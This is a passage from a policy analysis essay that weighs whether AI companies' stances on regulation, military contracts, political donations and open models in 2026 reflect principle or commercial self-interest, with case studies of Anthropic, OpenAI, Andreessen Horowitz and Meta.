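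Competition makes a developer's conduct hard to judge, because a company that would lose by slowing down alone can sensibly keep racing while it asks for a law. Its conduct is more telling on matters that don't depend on rivals, such as whether it is honest about its own lobbying.

The substitute test can sometimes use real companies in place of the imaginary person. If several companies have the same interest and only one takes a position, the interest alone doesn't explain the position. A position that fails this test is poor evidence of principle, though the speaker may still be sincere.

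The tests also overlap. Someone with no principle would avoid a position with a real cost, so a position that passes the cost test will usually pass the substitution test too. Adding up the passes would therefore count some evidence twice.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's contracts with the US military had always excluded the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both exclusions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27. The day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

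The refusal put a $200 million contract at risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (2026). The Pentagon also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would make every US military contractor choose between using Claude and working for the Pentagon, as SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon officials threaten to blacklist Anthropic over its military chatbot policies* (2026) explained. Officials also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more control over the company's products. Amodei pointed out that the label treated Claude as a danger to national security, while using the Act treated it as essential.

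Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell described the dispute differently. He said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and wanted only to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. On this view, the dispute was about whether a supplier may forbid the government to do something legal. The Pentagon had a serious point, because most people would not want an arms manufacturer to have a veto over military policy.

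Amodei answered that surveillance law is out of date. Agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law doesn't rule out the surveillance he feared. His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He said he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but that it hadn't accepted.

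Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on the day of the deadline, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, which Anthropic challenged in court. Anthropic could afford to lose the $200 million contract, since it says it had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The possible loss of every customer that also sells to the military was probably much more serious, and it was much harder to estimate.

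The best evidence that principle played a part comes from comparing Anthropic with its rivals. Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon contracts, and all four companies had a commercial reason to agree, but Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as the last of the four not to supply a new internal military network.

The refusal would have been reckless as a marketing move, which is how a skeptic might explain it. It may have helped Anthropic hire researchers who don't want to work on weapons and win customers who care about privacy, but the company had no way of knowing that these gains would outweigh the damage from a label that, according to Amodei, the government had never applied to an American company.

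This episode is weaker evidence about regulation. Anthropic was resisting government power over its products, and a company can do that sincerely without wanting a regulator to supervise it.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The two documents differ on several important points.

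| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; officials could rate them and assign the best | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who pays them | Government or a common industry fund | Developers may pay, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Blocking a model | Several options, one of which requires a court | Only through a federal court |
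| State law | Override only if federal rules are at least as strong as the framework's | Override of state frontier laws |

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk, but mainly to decide what companies must plan for and report. They are much harder to meet as a condition for blocking a release, because it is hard to prove that a risk is imminent when nobody outside the company has used the model yet.

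Hashim (2026) made the fullest criticism in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He argues that the draft was much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act, for three main reasons.

First, the draft set no standards for evaluators and did not let the Commerce Department write any. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

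Hashim's second objection is to the role of the courts. To stop a model, Commerce would have to prove its case to a judge, who would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft didn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

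He also objects that the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The Commerce Department couldn't tighten the rules either, so that would take another act of Congress. This is a strange design for a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, thinks AI may fully automate its own improvement next year.

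Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, and with ways of handling escaped models and research automated by AI. But he thinks the rest shows that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

Hashim partly accepts a more sympathetic explanation. By October the Trump administration had punished Anthropic over the Pentagon contract and forced it to withdraw two models. A company with that experience has good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department, as does anyone who worries about officials abusing their power. But fair treatment requires only that a court can review the decision. A court can do that while giving extra weight to the findings of the experts who tested the model and considering the harm on both sides.

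Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the June proposals into legal language for a few offices that had asked for it. He said it didn't include everything the company wants passed, and that some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were too new to include. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

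Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company tells Congress what it wants by circulating a bill. Legislators bargain down from an industry's proposal more often than up, so the defense that the draft left things out is weak. The newness of the pacing ideas also doesn't explain why the evaluators became less independent between June and October.

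On December 7, Amodei went further than Cimino. In a post reproduced in Chinese in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), he admitted that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill and that the text's override of state law was too broad. He defended the company's general approach as pragmatic, writing that it had tried to get the strictest rules that could realistically pass and had drawn criticism from both opponents of regulation and safety advocates. He promised that Anthropic would support all five parts of his November outline, including rules that can delay or block a release on safety grounds, with federal law mainly as a floor.

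That promise is unusually easy to check because the draft SAFE AI Act contains most of the measures in that outline and leaves stronger state laws in force. If Anthropic endorses the bill or lobbies to strengthen it, the October draft will look like a mistake. If the company praises the bill's goals but works to remove its power over releases, Hashim's explanation will look much more convincing.

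### The super PAC money

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI industry's money for the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The table combines federal filings with press reports, chiefly *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analyzes Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

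| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, $25 million; Ben Horowitz, $25 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together | Anthropic, at least $20 million, to the linked nonprofit Public First Action; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Primaries | About $27 million | About $23 million |
| Of which on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
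| General election | About $10 million, mostly in safe seats | No total reported |

These figures are incomplete. Nonprofits such as Public First Action and Build American AI, which is linked to Leading the Future, don't have to name their donors to the FEC. Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes it hard to see who finally received the money, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group has complained to the FEC that this breaks disclosure rules.

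Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. The condition matters less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money to pay for its other work, which leaves more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and an author of the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on him at $21.3 million, somewhat less than the separate figures in the table imply. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

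Leading the Future spent millions to defeat Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and he lost, but the group gained little else. Lasher, who won the seat, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it didn't go to an opponent of regulation. Bores said afterward that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Leading the Future later endorsed the RAISE Act, according to Transformer. Other legislators may still have learned that writing an AI bill can bring $8 million of attack ads, and that deterrent could be worth more to the donors than one seat.

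Both networks became more cautious after that. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The competitive general election race on which Leading the Future spent the most was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

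In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although the candidate it had spent the most on also lost. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races called by the next morning in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money. Their side lost nine.

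These results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. White's count includes cryptocurrency groups, which spent much more than the AI groups, and Republicans did badly almost everywhere. Win rates in safe seats show even less, because a PAC can buy an impressive record by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026) makes this point about the cryptocurrency groups in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Stan also reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which is a better sign of the public mood. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

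### OpenAI's policies and Brockman's gifts

In June 2026, OpenAI asked for mandatory federal testing of frontier models. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had already given $25 million to a political network that spent heavily to defeat a candidate who wrote a state AI safety law.

OpenAI defends the gifts as personal. In its June 1 statement, it wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. Brockman said in May that he didn't agree with all of the network's spending decisions. But he has also described his political spending as serving OpenAI's mission, which makes it harder to separate his actions from the company's.

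Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work and that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI had given any money, and OpenAI said that the Brockmans hadn't funded Build American AI either. Leamer may have been treating Brockman and OpenAI as the same donor. OpenAI acknowledges that its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, gave advice when Leading the Future was starting.

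OpenAI's own lobbying is better evidence than its president's donations. The company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees objected, it withdrew its support and endorsed the much stronger SB 315. So its lobbying didn't match its talk of accountability until the spring of 2026, and matched it better afterward.

The super PAC network ran a $10 million campaign in 2025 for overriding state laws, but its group Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did. The legislature had passed the bill by then, so the network gave up nothing by endorsing it.

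Brockman also stopped giving. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would donate $50 million in total, but the second half never arrived. About ten days after OpenAI's June statement, he told employees that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" and that he had no plans to give more. He didn't say that he had changed his mind about regulation. Stan (2026) notes in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman never announced his decision publicly.

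The cost test unexpectedly suggests that Brockman's gifts may reflect a sincere belief in light regulation. The gifts angered his own employees. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that he had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, and that a boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. Someone who cared only about OpenAI's image wouldn't have taken these risks, but Brockman may equally have accepted them to gain friends in Washington. In September, he signed the White House accord on independent audits on OpenAI's behalf. The accord carries no penalties, so signing it didn't contradict his donations to Leading the Future.

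### Andreessen Horowitz and small companies

Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as the defender of "Little Tech", but it has also owned stakes in larger AI companies such as OpenAI, Musk's xAI and Mistral, the best-known French developer. Marc Andreessen joined Meta's board in 2008 and was still a director in 2024, when Meta and his firm were both fighting SB 1047. As a director, he owed a legal duty to the shareholders of Meta, one of the giants that a defender of small companies might be expected to oppose.

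The firm can reply that its self-interest makes it more credible. Investors in startups earn most of their money when small companies become large ones, so they notice burdens that a legislator might overlook. This argument is good when a rule would hurt every company the firm has invested in, but much weaker when the rule would burden OpenAI and spare a startup with ten employees.

SB 53's revenue threshold spares small companies some of its requirements, so concern for small companies doesn't explain why Andreessen Horowitz objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. The objection could come from a principle about the powers of states, which the firm has argued for at length, or from its investments in large developers.

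Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying matches its speeches. The firm has said since 2025 that states shouldn't regulate the development of models, and the American Innovators Network, a group it backs, opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315. But Leading the Future, a super PAC that received $50 million from the firm's founders, ended up on the opposite side from that group when it endorsed the RAISE Act. Transformer suggests that the super PAC was trying to please both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as their views diverged.

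The June 2026 delays to models from Anthropic and OpenAI were a good test of whether Andreessen Horowitz applies its principles to its allies. Its founders had backed Trump partly because they disliked Biden's approach to AI, and now Trump's Commerce Department was holding back models without a published standard. If the firm opposes government control over releases on principle, it should have objected as strongly as it did to SB 1047. David Sacks did object in public. It is harder to know what the firm told the administration, because its chief lobbyist could phone senior White House officials. A firm with that access may protest forcefully in private, or may stay quiet to protect its access.

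Andreessen's $25 million donation is weak evidence of belief because it could also be a profitable investment. If his firm's AI holdings were worth $20 billion (an invented figure), the founders' combined $50 million would pay for itself if it raised the value of those holdings by 0.25%. Likewise, Anthropic's $20 million would be a cheap investment if it led to a law that suited the company.

### Meta and openness

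Meta argues that open models spread power and let outsiders find flaws. In 2024 Zuckerberg made this case at length and said that openness suited Meta, because the company earns its money from advertising, not from selling access to models. Free models also make it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge for theirs. His candor is to his credit, but openness still cost Meta less than it would have cost a company that relies on subscriptions.

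Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it published, citing safety. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without releasing the model's weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Three months later, it signed Nvidia's letter supporting open models.

Meta never promised to publish everything, and it is hard to fault a company for holding back a model it considers dangerous. But if safety can justify keeping a model closed, then openness has to be judged case by case, which is roughly Amodei's argument for mandatory tests. Commercial reasons could also explain Meta's shift away from openness, since a company that has spent tens of billions of dollars to catch up has more to lose by giving away its best model than it did when it was behind.

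### How the cases compare

In the table below, a pass means the evidence favors principle over self-interest. A fail means it doesn't, or that the leader's actions contradict the claim. Each row tests only one claim, so the marks are not an overall judgment of any company.

| Claim | Cost | Timing | Text | Conduct | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: some military uses are unacceptable | Pass | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Pass |
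| Anthropic: Congress should bind frontier developers | Unclear | Unclear | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| OpenAI: frontier testing should be mandatory | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Andreessen Horowitz: rules on development hurt small companies | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
| Meta: open models are better for everyone | Fail | Unclear | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Anthropic passes the cost test in the Pentagon case, but readers who think reputation is its main asset could change that result to unclear. They would have to believe that Amodei expected to gain from the dispute, which is doubtful given the size of the threats. Anthropic's result on the conduct test is unclear in this case because the two limits restrict customers more than they restrict Anthropic.

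The marks for Anthropic's position on regulation are more open to dispute. Someone who accepts Amodei's account of pragmatic bargaining would change the fail on text to unclear, and Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 supports that reading. The pass on conduct would become a fail if the pause commitments that the company dropped in February were given more weight. Anthropic passes here because it invited outside evaluators before any law required it to, a real step that took fairly little sacrifice. The leaked draft fails on substitution because a company that only wanted light and predictable federal rules could have written much the same bill. Amodei's plan for a speed limit would do better on that test.

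OpenAI's results depend heavily on whether Brockman's donations count as the company's lobbying. A reader who excludes them and judges only what OpenAI has done since June could reasonably give it a pass on text. OpenAI fails on timing because Altman opposed prior approval in 2025, although its defenders can say that he had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, before the company had much to gain from a law. It passes on conduct because it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some of its work, though a skeptic could attribute this to fear of selling a bad product.

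Andreessen was hostile to regulation long before he invested in AI, so his admirers could argue for a pass on timing. But he has been a technology founder or investor for his whole career, so his view has always served his financial interests. Meta has the same problem, because it began publishing strong models when it was behind and had good reason to weaken its rivals. A reader who believes that Meta withheld Muse Spark mainly for safety could change its fail on conduct to unclear. That reader should then expect Meta to publish the model once it has tested the risks, or else explain what the tests found.
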